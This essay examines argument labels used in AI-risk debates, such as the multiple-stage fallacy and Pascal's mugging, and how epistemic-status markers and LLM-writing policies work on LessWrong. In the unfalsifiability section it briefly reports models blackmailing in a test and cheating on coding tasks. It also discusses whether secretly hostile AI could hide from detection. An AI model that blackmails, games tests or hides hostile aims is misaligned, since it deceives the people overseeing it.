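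A charge of motte-and-bailey is correct if the same person asserts a strong claim, defends only a weaker one when challenged, and then carries on as if they had defended the strong one. Someone who retreats to the weaker claim and stays there has conceded the point. If one person holds the strong claim and another holds the weak one, neither has done anything wrong.

Sceptics of AI risk make a similar charge against the best-known people who warn about it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or how easily they could be made friendly, yet say that any new evidence that seems to contradict their theory was always compatible with it. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their old claims or made them too vague to be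 proved wrong. Only reinterpretation could be a motte-and-bailey. To prove it, a critic would need an early prediction, a later passage that weakens it, and a return to the original.

Other writers have said that the arguments for AI risk "shifted" or "drifted". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replies that the basic idea has stayed much the same, at least for him: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were bad, might have reason to take power from humans. Some people treat a sudden jump in AI abilities as essential to the argument, but he never has. Supporters can also change an argument because they have learned from objections, which is a fault only if they go back to the old version when it suits them.

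One exchange about Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a borderline case of motte-and-bailey. Bentham's Bulldog complained that the book does not justify extreme pessimism. Harms answered that its thesis is "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. He even thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is making a mistake. Harms still asserts the strong claim, so this is not a clear retreat to the motte. He has only lowered how much he expects one short book to persuade readers.

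Shackel wrote that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal". *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016), a post on a philosophy blog, says that obscurities in his discussion complicate some of his stronger claims, including this one. One reason to doubt that the diagnosis is always fatal is that it concerns how someone defended a claim. The claim may still be true, and someone else may have a better defence of it.

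### Isolated demands for rigor

Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) opens with a story by the philosopher John Perry. Heraclitus taught that nobody can step into the same river twice, because it is always changing. Perry imagines a neighbour claiming Heraclitus's ox on the grounds that it too had changed since Heraclitus bought it. Heraclitus, he suggests, would quickly have adopted a looser standard of identity to keep the ox.

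A critic makes an isolated demand for rigor when they hold an opponent's claim to a standard that they don't apply to comparable claims they accept. The standard itself may be good, and a critic who applies it to everyone is not at fault.

Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies, and that their main chapter on misalignment offers "effectively zero empirical research". On the EA Forum, one commenter criticised Barnett and colleagues for insisting that only empirical evidence counts. Another argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so people have to reason about it in advance. Neither commenter used Alexander's label, but both thought this standard was unfair.

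Barnett and colleagues had partly answered this in the essay. They ask only for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an existing hostile superintelligence. That standard is reasonable, but it also applies to their own view that developers will be able to correct AI systems step by step as they become powerful. They support this view with the record from GPT-1 to GPT-5, over which the models became much more controllable, and with analogies to Microsoft and an imaginary line of genetically enhanced humans. The GPT record is real evidence, but extending it to systems that can resist correction requires theory, as their opponents' argument does.

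The charge of unfalsifiability is weaker than the essay's title suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour by existing models, such as blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, as evidence for their theory. By conservation of expected evidence, good behaviour would then have to count against the theory at least slightly. Barnett and colleagues also treat the theory as something evidence can count against when they argue that the cited behaviour looks human rather than alien, and so supports the opposite conclusion. The two sides could more usefully discuss how strongly the models' behaviour counts for or against the theory.

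### Multiplying six probabilities

*The multiple stage fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes how anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and assigning each a moderate probability. Writing after Trump's success, Yudkowsky used the example of an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance. Six even chances multiply to about the same figure, 1 in 64.

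Yudkowsky identified three errors that produce the low number:

- The forecaster doesn't update enough on the earlier stages. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky says that anyone judging a later stage has to assume that every prior stage went through.
- The event could also happen by a route that skips some of the stages.
- People avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, even where these are correct.

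According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this fallacy. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, and those figures might have sounded rash without a market behind them.

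Carlsmith's report has become the standard AI example. He divided the argument that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before. Soares gave his own probabilities for the steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, choosing them quickly and to the nearest 5%.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
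| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Making it safe in practice is much harder than making a version that looks attractive to deploy but would seek power | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
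| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

The overall probability depends heavily on how close each step's probability is to 100%. Six steps at 50% give 1.6%, and six at 90% give 53%. To reach 90% overall, a forecaster would need an average of about 98% per step, and few people would feel comfortable assigning probabilities that high to six steps in a row.

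Soares objected that someone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for Carlsmith's six steps and 12.5% for a three-step version in the report's appendix. Carlsmith's answer of 5% falls between the two, so Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the method.

Multiplying is still valid. For three steps, the rule is

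P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

and it holds for any events. The mistake is to put in P(B) and P(C), as if the earlier steps had taught the forecaster nothing.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three bad steps has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance. If the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second step now has an 82% chance and, if that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. The probability of all three is therefore 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%, whereas multiplying the three separate 50% chances gives only 12.5%. Soares had this sort of common cause in mind when he wrote that later probabilities should become extreme.

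Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He warned in his report that readers may fail to imagine how they would update if the earlier steps happened, and that people reluctant to give very high probabilities will get lower answers from longer lists. He called his estimate a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. When he tried low and high figures for each step, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%.

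Carlsmith also restated the argument as a list of ways things could go well, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares was unimpressed because any one of those ways was enough, so moderate probabilities would again favour survival. He sketched the reverse case, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and take it seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that this version depends on humanity needing all three, which is far from certain.

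He answered mainly that some arguments do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thought AI arriving by 2070, alignment being a serious problem, and humanity failing to solve it were separate claims that a person could doubt for largely unrelated reasons. He accepted that a common cause, such as a very fast rise in AI abilities or general incompetence in society's response, could link some steps.

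In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10%. The note in his report gives no new probabilities for the separate steps, but he had told Soares he was thinking of raising the fifth, because a world where rogue AI has done a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to losing control. Doubling the fifth from 40% to 80% would bring his total to about 10%.

The fallacy probably explains some of the gap between the two men, but their specific disagreements matter more, and people can debate those without deciding whether anyone committed a fallacy. If Carlsmith adopted only Soares's figures for the third and fifth steps, his total would rise from 5% to 27%. Soares expected few warning disasters before a fatal one, and cited the response to Covid-19 as evidence that society would waste any warning it got. Carlsmith thought that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would provoke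 research bans and perhaps threats of war.

The same dispute returned after Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control, by multiplying five probabilities:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but said he hadn't committed it, because at each stage he had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people also make the opposite error, forgetting that a story with many necessary parts is less likely than any one of them. Harms replied that saying "this is conditional" doesn't guarantee that someone has really updated.

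Harms has a good case on the third factor. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 70% chance that ordinary training will align AI, and another 70% chance that better methods will succeed if ordinary training fails. But a failure of ordinary training would be evidence that the problem is hard, so it should probably lower his confidence in the better methods. If he reduced the second figure to 40%, his total would double to about 5%. Perhaps he has already allowed for this. If so, he could say how confident he would be in the better methods if he knew nothing about ordinary training.

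*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages gives estimates of AI takeover that are systematically too low. Its author is 75% confident that its claims are largely correct. Pessimists can make the same mistake. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI each year, without asking what surviving the earlier years would show. Over a century, this yields a 63% chance that everybody dies. In a LessWrong dialogue, a character challenges the argument that two dozen things will change when AI becomes stronger than people, and that developers must get every one right at the first attempt. With a 95% chance on each, developers would have only a 29% chance of getting them all right, but the character objects that one good method might solve many of the problems together.

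### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky introduced the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his example, a stranger threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people unless you give him five dollars. You don't believe him, but if the number is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to make paying worthwhile. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

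An argument is a Pascal's mugging if it depends on a probability too small for anyone to estimate, and that probability matters only because the stakes are huge. Large stakes alone are not enough. The argument for buying fire insurance, for example, involves a large possible loss, but the chance of a fire is high enough to estimate.

*Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), from Reflective Altruism, a blog critical of effective altruism, names an argument used in disputes about AI and other long-term risks. The "nontrivial probability gambit" is the argument that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. On this argument, if one credible model implies that the stakes are enormous, it hardly matters how many others imply that they are low.

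People who worry about AI can answer that they are not talking about tiny probabilities. Carlsmith's estimate is over 10%, and Bentham's Bulldog, who calls himself a rosy optimist among people who have studied the subject, thinks AI is much more likely than a car accident to kill the average reader. Even a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

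That answer is convincing for a government that can change the risk noticeably, but less so for one person deciding whether to donate. A gift that lowers the risk by one in ten billion saves an expected 0.8 lives among people alive today, but nobody can measure so small a change. If the donor then counts trillions of future people, almost any gift looks worthwhile, and the charge of Pascal's mugging becomes fair.

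The 1% argument also has a gap that the label doesn't describe. If building advanced AI could ruin the long-term future under one credible model, there may be another under which failing to build it could. The stakes are then high either way, so people still have to compare the models to know which action is safer.

### Reference class tennis

Psychologists call it taking the outside view when someone forecasts an event by asking how often similar events have happened. The similar events form a reference class. In reference class tennis, each side answers the other's reference class with a different one. For example, one side says that AI is a new technology, and new technologies have not wiped out humanity. The other side says that AI is closer to a more capable species, and that other species often die out when one arrives. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial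 collaboration started from much the same pair of comparisons.

The charge of reference class tennis is correct if the choice of class largely determines the forecast and neither side gives a reason for preferring its own class other than the forecast it produces. One LessWrong user suggested that the outside view works when you have a dozen examples that differ from your case no more than they differ from one another. Christmas shopping meets that condition, because last year's trip was much like this year's. The user thought that choosing one class out of a hundred to forecast AI in 20 years' time amounts to assuming the conclusion.

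Defenders reply that forecasters always have many possible classes to choose from, even in the tournaments where careful forecasters do well. The alternative is to reason from the details of the case, which people often do badly, so even a rough comparison may be an improvement. A forecaster can also combine several classes. Suppose someone estimates a 1% risk from the technology class and a 40% risk from the species class. The combined estimate is 20.5% if the two classes get equal weight, and about 5% if the species class gets a weight of one in ten. A critic can then challenge the choice of weights.

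In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo recommended that people stop saying "outside view". He had once urged forecasters to use it far more, but now thought the term did more harm than good. From his memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed the many things people called by that name, including counting similar cases, drawing a single analogy, and distrusting a conclusion because it sounds weird. There is evidence that counting similar cases works, but using the same name for the other methods gave them a good reputation that this evidence doesn't support.

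Kokotajlo still approves of reference classes, analogies and extrapolated trends, and wants people to say which they are using. A later reader thought he had gone too far, because avoiding a word for a while can remind people what they meant by it, but banning it permanently removes a useful concept. Bentham's Bulldog shows why Kokotajlo was worried. He justified his doubts about the steps to catastrophe by taking "the outside view on each step", and Harms answered that nobody can do that after imagining a detailed chain of events. If Bentham's Bulldog had listed the similar cases he had in mind, Harms could have responded to them.

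### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The safe uncertainty fallacy, which Alexander describes in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), is the argument that a situation is completely uncertain, nobody can predict how it will go, and "Therefore, it'll be fine." According to Alexander, people reasoned this way for years when they thought powerful AI must be far away because nobody knew when it would arrive.

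The charge is correct only if someone uses ignorance itself as a reason to expect safety. A person may instead have another reason, such as a good record with similar risks, or may only be rejecting a confident prediction of disaster.

Alexander was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that the effects of AI are radically uncertain and that society should go ahead with it. In the same post, Cowen pointed out that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, and argued that a society that turns away from greater intelligence has problems of its own. These are reasons for going ahead, though disputable ones, so Cowen committed the fallacy only if his conclusion rests on the uncertainty alone.

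Uncertainty can be a good reason to worry less about one particular scenario. Carlsmith says that the scenario in his report feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He tried to include this doubt in his estimate and still thought the risk disturbingly high. Pessimists can make the opposite mistake by arguing that AI will kill everyone because nobody understands it. Bentham's Bulldog rightly says that the difficulty of predicting the future counts against extreme confidence in either direction.

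### Are these really fallacies?

In 2015, the philosophers Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci objected to fallacy names in general with an argument they call the fallacy fork. If critics define a fallacy so strictly that the reasoning is always bad, they will seldom find anyone who commits it. If they define it loosely enough to cover what people really say, it will include many reasonable arguments.

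Alexander's fallacy fits the fork well. The strict version is so bad that he tells readers it isn't supposed to make sense, and Cowen can reply that he had other reasons. The loose version, doubting disaster because the future is hard to predict, includes Carlsmith's sensible caution. The strict version of the multiple-stage fallacy is multiplying probabilities that ignore the earlier stages, which Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog both explicitly tried to avoid. The loose version is getting a low probability from several steps, which is correct in the shark and lightning example.

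The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford offer a way past the fork. On their Bayesian account, the strength of many supposed fallacies depends on the probabilities involved. Arguing from a lack of evidence, for example, is weak if nobody has looked and strong if many people have looked carefully.

Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. Suppose a reader thinks the systems are equally likely to be friendly or secretly hostile, and has a 99% chance of seeing no plot if they are friendly. If hostile systems would be caught 90% of the time, seeing no plot should raise the reader's confidence that the systems are friendly to 91%. If hostile systems would escape detection 90% of the time, that confidence should rise only to 52%. The argument has the same form in both cases, so no label for it would help the reader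 choose between the two figures.

Each side uses a story to support its assumption. Barnett and colleagues compare the suspicion of hidden motives to suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* is a parable about a swindler, Bernie Bankman, who repays his first investors to attract more money. Concluding from the repayments that he is honest takes a theory, just as suspecting him does. It is reasonable to trust the cookies because very few colleagues are poisoners, but the repayments are no reason to trust Bankman, since a swindler would make them too. To decide which story today's AI resembles, people have to estimate how common hidden hostility is and how well a hostile system could hide it.

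A label can shorten a debate when both sides know the conditions for using it and the critic says which one the argument meets. Bentham's Bulldog had heard of the multiple-stage fallacy, so he could answer the accusation in one paragraph, before Harms made it. Harms could then ask whether Bentham's Bulldog had updated enough and whether he had left out other routes to disaster.

In a LessWrong exchange about Carlsmith's report, one user used the same label in place of an answer, dismissing the 5% as a "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate" that gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another user agreed that the report committed the fallacy but pointed out that the 80% was for strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system. The first user accepted the correction. Another participant offered a bet and suggested spending of over $1 billion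 a year as the threshold for "strong incentives". The user who had made the correction would have given that step about 90%, or perhaps 95%, with the remaining doubt mostly about whether other kinds of AI would prove more useful. Changing Carlsmith's 80% to 95% raises his total only from 5.1% to 6.1%.

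## Honest information or a sign of membership

A confidence marker such as "80% confident", like the name of a fallacy, takes seconds to write, whether or not it is accurate. It therefore looks like what economists call cheap talk, a message that is as easy to send when it is false as when it is true. A costly signal is harder or more expensive to send when it is false. Whether readers learn anything from the marker depends largely on what happens to people who use it carelessly.

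### A careful author, a careless author and one phrase

Suppose Greta has tested her claim about a safety method, while Hugo has only skimmed a paper about his. Claims researched like Greta's turn out to be true 80% of the time, and claims researched like Hugo's 50%. Readers pay more attention to a post that says "80% confident", so if nobody ever checks, both Greta and Hugo will write it. With equal numbers of careful and careless authors, 65% of the claims with the phrase are true, the same share readers would have expected without it.

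Readers who work this out will stop paying extra attention. But they may also become suspicious of anyone who leaves the phrase out, so authors may keep using it after it stops being informative.

Suppose someone checks every claim a year later, and an author loses c points of reputation if a claim marked "80% confident" was false. On average, Greta gains 5 − 0.2c points by writing the phrase, and Hugo gains 5 − 0.5c. If c is 15, Greta gains 2 points and Hugo loses 2.5, so only Greta writes it and readers can rely on it. The same holds for any penalty between 10 and 25 points. Below 10, Hugo still gains by writing the phrase, and above 25 even Greta loses by writing it, because one in five of her claims is false. If readers check only one claim in ten, the penalty has to be between 100 and 250 points.

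Readers can use effort to tell the two authors apart without any later check. Suppose an author gets readers' attention, worth 5 points, only by linking to the code and results of a test. Greta already has these, and tidying them up takes 1 point of effort, so she gains 4. Hugo would have to run the test or fake it, which would take 8 points of effort, so he would lose 3. Writing "I spent ten hours on this" doesn't work as well, because Hugo can write that too.

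A statement that anyone could easily make can also be informative when the author has no reason to mislead. Someone who wants help finding a mistake gains nothing by pointing readers to the wrong section, so "I'm least sure of section 3" is fairly believable. A general statement of low confidence is less believable because it can protect an author from blame.

Karma doesn't depend on whether forecasts come true, so the forums rely mostly on informal penalties. If careless use of a marker hurts an author at all, it is usually because particular readers remember it.

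### The argument that markers are honest information

People who think the markers are informative can set out their argument like this:

1. Markers track belief, so an author who writes "80%" is surer of the claim than one who writes "60%".
2. Readers notice when an author misuses them.
3. Readers then trust that author's markers less.

If all three are true, careless authors lose influence and the markers stay useful.

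Some of the best evidence that markers reflect what writers believe is Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder, which he moved in the direction he had announced. However, many people were watching that forecast, while most writers who put "fairly confident" above a post face much less scrutiny.

A marker can also become so common that it no longer distinguishes one piece of work from another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations in more than boilerplate terms. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. Authors seem to admit limitations much more often than they get another team to repeat the work, which takes far more effort.

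Ten papers is a small sample, and Navaie coded it alone. The 95% confidence interval for independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%, so the practice could be uncommon rather than absent. Navaie is also proposing a code of conduct to fix the problem. Almost every paper has a limitations section, but the contents can differ a great deal, so the section may still help readers who read it closely.

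titotal's critique of AI 2027 shows how much misuse a determined reader can find. A less clear case appears in the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, a March 2026 announcement by the site's team. Moderators had curated a post about solar storms (selected it for wider promotion). One reader doubted that the post was basically correct but hesitated to say so, for fear of being wrong or causing a pile-on. A moderator defended the decision, saying people had talked themselves into seeing major errors for no good reason. Jeffrey Heninger then reported that he had shown the post to an expert, and that its plasma physics was mostly wrong. The moderator tentatively accepted that there were more errors than he would have wanted, but still thought the main thesis was fine.

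Readers caught the errors, and a moderator publicly reconsidered, but only after the site had promoted the post. Catching the errors took specialist knowledge, and the first reader to doubt the post nearly kept quiet. A misplaced "fairly confident" is harder to catch than bad physics because no expert can look up how sure the author should have been.

TsviBT (2025) defends the third premise in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, and argues that people who assert something in public should stake some of their reputation on it. On this account, readers track how reliable each person is in different subjects, and perhaps separately for remarks that begin "this is just a guess but". They give more credit to people who have been right and less to those who have been wrong. An author can't escape blame for a false claim by saying afterwards that nobody should have taken it seriously, unless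 that was clear from the context at the time. An epistemic status is one way to make it clear.

TsviBT describes how readers ought to behave, and to some extent do, but doesn't measure their behaviour. Readers would also need a long record of an author's claims to do this well. Suppose someone has seen five of an author's "80%" claims resolved, and four were true. That result is only 2.6 times as likely from an author like Greta as from one like Hugo. Eight true claims out of ten would be about seven times as likely. Few alignment authors have published ten forecasts that anyone could check by now, and a reader new to an author has only the marker to go on.

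### The argument that markers are signs of membership

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Newcomers copy the markers from established members.
2. Whether an author uses them depends more on how far the author belongs than on how unsure the author is.
3. Readers trust a post more for having them, whatever they say.

Research on other online communities supports the claim about copying. *Legends* (Armstrong and Ruths, 2020), a paper about famous old Reddit posts, reviews several studies. Two found that becoming a core member of a community means adopting its norms, and that people who conform more closely are more committed to the group. Another found that communities tend to respond better to contributions written in their own style.

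LessWrong's guide and its review of first posts push newcomers in the same direction. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of AI risk posts on LessWrong, describes the review as gatekeeping and argues that karma reinforces habits such as humility, charity and reasoning with probabilities. It cites an earlier piece on the site's culture for the claim about karma and does not test whether posts with stated probabilities get more votes.

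A copied convention can still be meaningful, though. A chemistry student may write down margins of error because the teacher insists, and understand the reason later. An author who adds a header because everyone else does may start to ask how sure they are, which is the effect Raemon hoped effort notes would have. Copying would count against the markers only if authors never did more than copy.

The second premise is the most important and has the least direct evidence, since nobody seems to have counted who uses the markers and when. Joke headers fit it well, because they express no uncertainty and only regulars find them funny. The wording "epistemic status" also fits, since at least two forum users have concluded that it is unnecessary jargon. One of them planned to drop the words but keep the header, because it was an efficient way to qualify claims. If a post tells readers just as much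 without a piece of jargon, the jargon was probably there for some reason other than informing them.

As with hedges, anyone counting markers would have to compare posts on similar subjects. Established members may use more markers than newcomers only because they write more about the long-term future of AI, which is very uncertain.

The best evidence for the third premise is that posts in the local style tend to be better received, but this is only a correlation. People who have been on a forum for years may have learned both its style and what its readers already know, so their posts may deserve the better reception. Readers can also upvote a post without believing it.

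Forum users make much the same accusation about jargon in general. One argued that people who coin terms have an incentive to make them opaque, because knowing the jargon then separates insiders from pretenders. A newcomer complained that style, tone and fluency still determine who gets a hearing in a community that claims to care only whether an idea is true. Knowing the right references can earn status even when the content is trivial. Armstrong and Ruths cite research by Nissenbaum and Shifman in which people gained social recognition online through detailed knowledge of memes.

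Others think the barrier is useful. One reader, who had to ask a language model what "epistemic status" meant, found the jargon annoying but thought it kept out people who were a poor fit for the community. The reader also suggested that a group may need some isolation to develop original ideas. If so, a marker can be a sign of membership and still be good for the forum, though it doesn't help outsiders who want to know whether a claim is true.

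### Studies of the community

Several studies have looked at how closed the AI safety community is, which matters here because local habits last longer in a group that mostly talks to itself. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the community's "epistemic culture", the shared values and practices through which it produces knowledge. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes this culture as fusing members' moral convictions with their claims to knowledge, and says its members have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other in all four.

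On that account, an Alignment Forum post would be both research and a way of holding a group together. This fits the membership argument but doesn't refute the honesty argument, because a habit can strengthen a group and still help its members reason. The study interprets practices and does not test whether the resulting claims were accurate or well calibrated. One person who read the abstract on a forum criticized its writing but not its argument, saying that the main takeaway was hard to find and recommending shorter abstracts or more paragraph breaks.

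In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller mapped who had written papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers presented at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select the 6,442 about either field. About 83% of the co-authorship links joined researchers in the same field, more than chance would produce. Just 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the fields.

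The split may be less sharp than that suggests, since 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network, all with at least two papers, had published work that matched keywords from both fields. More importantly for the forums, Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and measured collaboration rather than writing style. Ethics researchers also work mostly with one another, so insularity alone can't explain why only one of the two groups is known for epistemic status headers.

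*Whose Safety?* (2026) compares the two fields by topic and method. It found that 94% of 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers relied on automated measurements and about 1% studied people. Almost none of the papers addressed the catastrophic risks that people in the field discuss in public. If most of the argument about catastrophe takes place outside peer-reviewed venues, readers have to judge it without referees and depend more on what authors say about their own confidence.

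*From Paperclips to Bombs* studied 884 posts about AI risk and alignment on the LessWrong forum, from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after it. A program compared each post with sample sentences about abstract dangers, such as a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips, and about present ones, such as criminals using chatbots. After the release, the posts shifted towards present dangers. Most authors wrote about both kinds, so the shift did not come from two rival camps.

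This is slight evidence against the idea that the forum mainly repeats its own beliefs, since forum writers responded to a change in the world. But they could have been following a new fashion, and the study measured what people wrote about, not how sure they said they were or whether they were right.

The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, funders, friends and partners, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of the work the article describes.) Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

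Altair's remark suggests a sensible use for membership signs. Vetting takes time, and someone who writes in a familiar way has probably read the same material. The shortcut fails when people treat a shared background as evidence that a claim is true. Transformer cites a group of researchers who think this could happen in work on scheming AI. They compare it to ape language research 50 years ago, when researchers who badly wanted a particular result read too much into the animals' behavior.

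Outsiders may read the same signs differently. According to the AI professor David Krueger, some established academics have concluded from unsupported claims on LessWrong that its users are very confident but know little. An epistemic status is unlikely to change these readers' minds. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Researchers who feel that way have little reason to explain their conventions to anyone else.

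According to the article, however, forum discussion is often quick, detailed and in good faith, whereas even a fast conference takes about three months, and some overworked reviewers now have ChatGPT do their reviews. Critics who find forum posts too trusting should compare them with peer review as it is actually practiced.

### Findings that would separate the two

The two arguments overlap, since newcomers can copy a marker and later use it honestly, but they lead to different predictions that researchers could test.

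| What to measure | If markers mainly inform | If markers mainly show membership |
|---|---|---|
| How often claims marked "60%" and "80%" come true | The 80% claims come true more often | There is little difference |
| Which authors use markers, among posts on similar subjects | Use varies with the strength of the evidence | Use varies with the author's time on the forum |
| How far readers trust the same post under different headers | Trust depends on what the header says | Almost any header raises trust |
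| What happens after several of an author's confident claims fail | Readers discount the next one | Readers go on trusting an established author |

A study of who uses markers could draw on data much like those in *From Paperclips to Bombs*, which include the text of the posts and each author's karma. A person would have to label the markers and judge the strength of the evidence without seeing who wrote each post.

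Testing readers' trust requires an experiment. Researchers could show people the same alignment post with an informative header, an uninformative header, or no header, and ask how likely the post's main claim is to be true. The participants should include both forum regulars and scientists who have never visited the site. If the uninformative header raised trust among regulars but not among the scientists, that would be strong evidence for the membership argument. If regulars ignored the uninformative header and responded sensibly to the informative one, they would have shown a skill that outsiders lack.

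### When a machine writes the markers

Language models provide another test, because they can produce every marker in this style with almost no effort. Anyone can ask one for a post with an epistemic status, a probability for each claim, two cruxes and a steelman, and get it within a minute. A "75%" in that post may not match any belief of the person who publishes it.

In the example of Greta and Hugo, readers could trust a link to test results because faking one took Hugo 8 points of effort. If a language model cuts that effort to half a point, he gains 4.5 points by faking, slightly more than Greta gains honestly. A commenter on LessWrong's 2026 announcement made this point, calling writing a "proof-of-work" that language models greatly weaken or destroy. Scoring claims later would still deter Hugo, because his would fail as often as before. Machine writing therefore makes effort a worse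 guide to quality, so an author's record matters more.

LessWrong's earlier policy, in force by March 2025, tried to preserve the effort behind posts. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* required established users to vouch for everything they posted and, if a model had helped, to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or an hour for a 3,000-word post. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time authors could not use any AI text. But readers can't see how long someone spent on a post, so moderators could enforce only the rule about style. Moderators later admitted that the policy had worked as an unofficial ban on machine-written text, which they had applied fairly consistently to new users and very inconsistently to existing ones.

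Enforcing a rule about style also gets harder as models improve. In the comments on the 2025 policy, one person was confident that many new submissions were machine-written but said it had become a lot harder to tell in the past month or two. Another had just seen a post on Hacker News, a technology forum, that had more than 70 upvotes but seemed to them vapid and obviously written by ChatGPT. If that judgement was right, readers approved of a fluent post with little content, though one post on another site is weak evidence.

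The policy of March 2026 requires authors to put machine-written text in a marked block that names the model. Machine-written text includes human text that a model has substantially rewritten and machine text that a person has edited. Authors need no label for light editing, for code, or for facts and arguments they found with a model's help but wrote up themselves. Software rejects posts with too much unlabelled machine text, and now does so for established users as well as new ones.

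The team took its main reason from TsviBT, who says the origin of a text matters even if a person and a machine produce exactly the same words, because readers want to know what a particular person thinks and to be able to ask that person questions. A person can explain, give examples, say what they are still unsure about and change their mind in later posts. The announcement applies this to stated confidence. It gives the example of a reader asking why an author is so sure of something, and the author replying that they didn't write that sentence and aren't that sure. It also warns that models add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change a text's meaning without the author noticing. If a model added the word "probably", it isn't evidence that the author has doubts.

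Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the policy would group his posts with worthless ones. He often dictates a complete rough draft, asks Google's Gemini to turn it into prose using samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. As he read the rules, he would have had to label several of his popular posts as machine-written, and readers would have taken the label as a sign to ignore them. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. He proposed a tag showing on a scale how much a model had contributed.

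A moderator replied that such a tag would miss the point. LessWrong authors often report experiences, such as surprise at a result, and if a model invented some of these, readers couldn't tell which ones from a "50% AI" label. Nanda suggested declaring instead that he stood by the post as much as if he had written every word. The moderator agreed that this was roughly the real standard but didn't trust authors to judge whether they met it, because new users often got it wrong and established users with high karma did so less often, but still too often.

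The moderator's testimony is also important evidence about confidence markers, because "I stand by this" is one. He was describing authors who apparently believed what they said but were mistaken about their own views. He was not accusing them of lying, and punishing dishonesty would not solve this problem. However, he gave no figures, and the failures he remembered would not have included authors he didn't notice.

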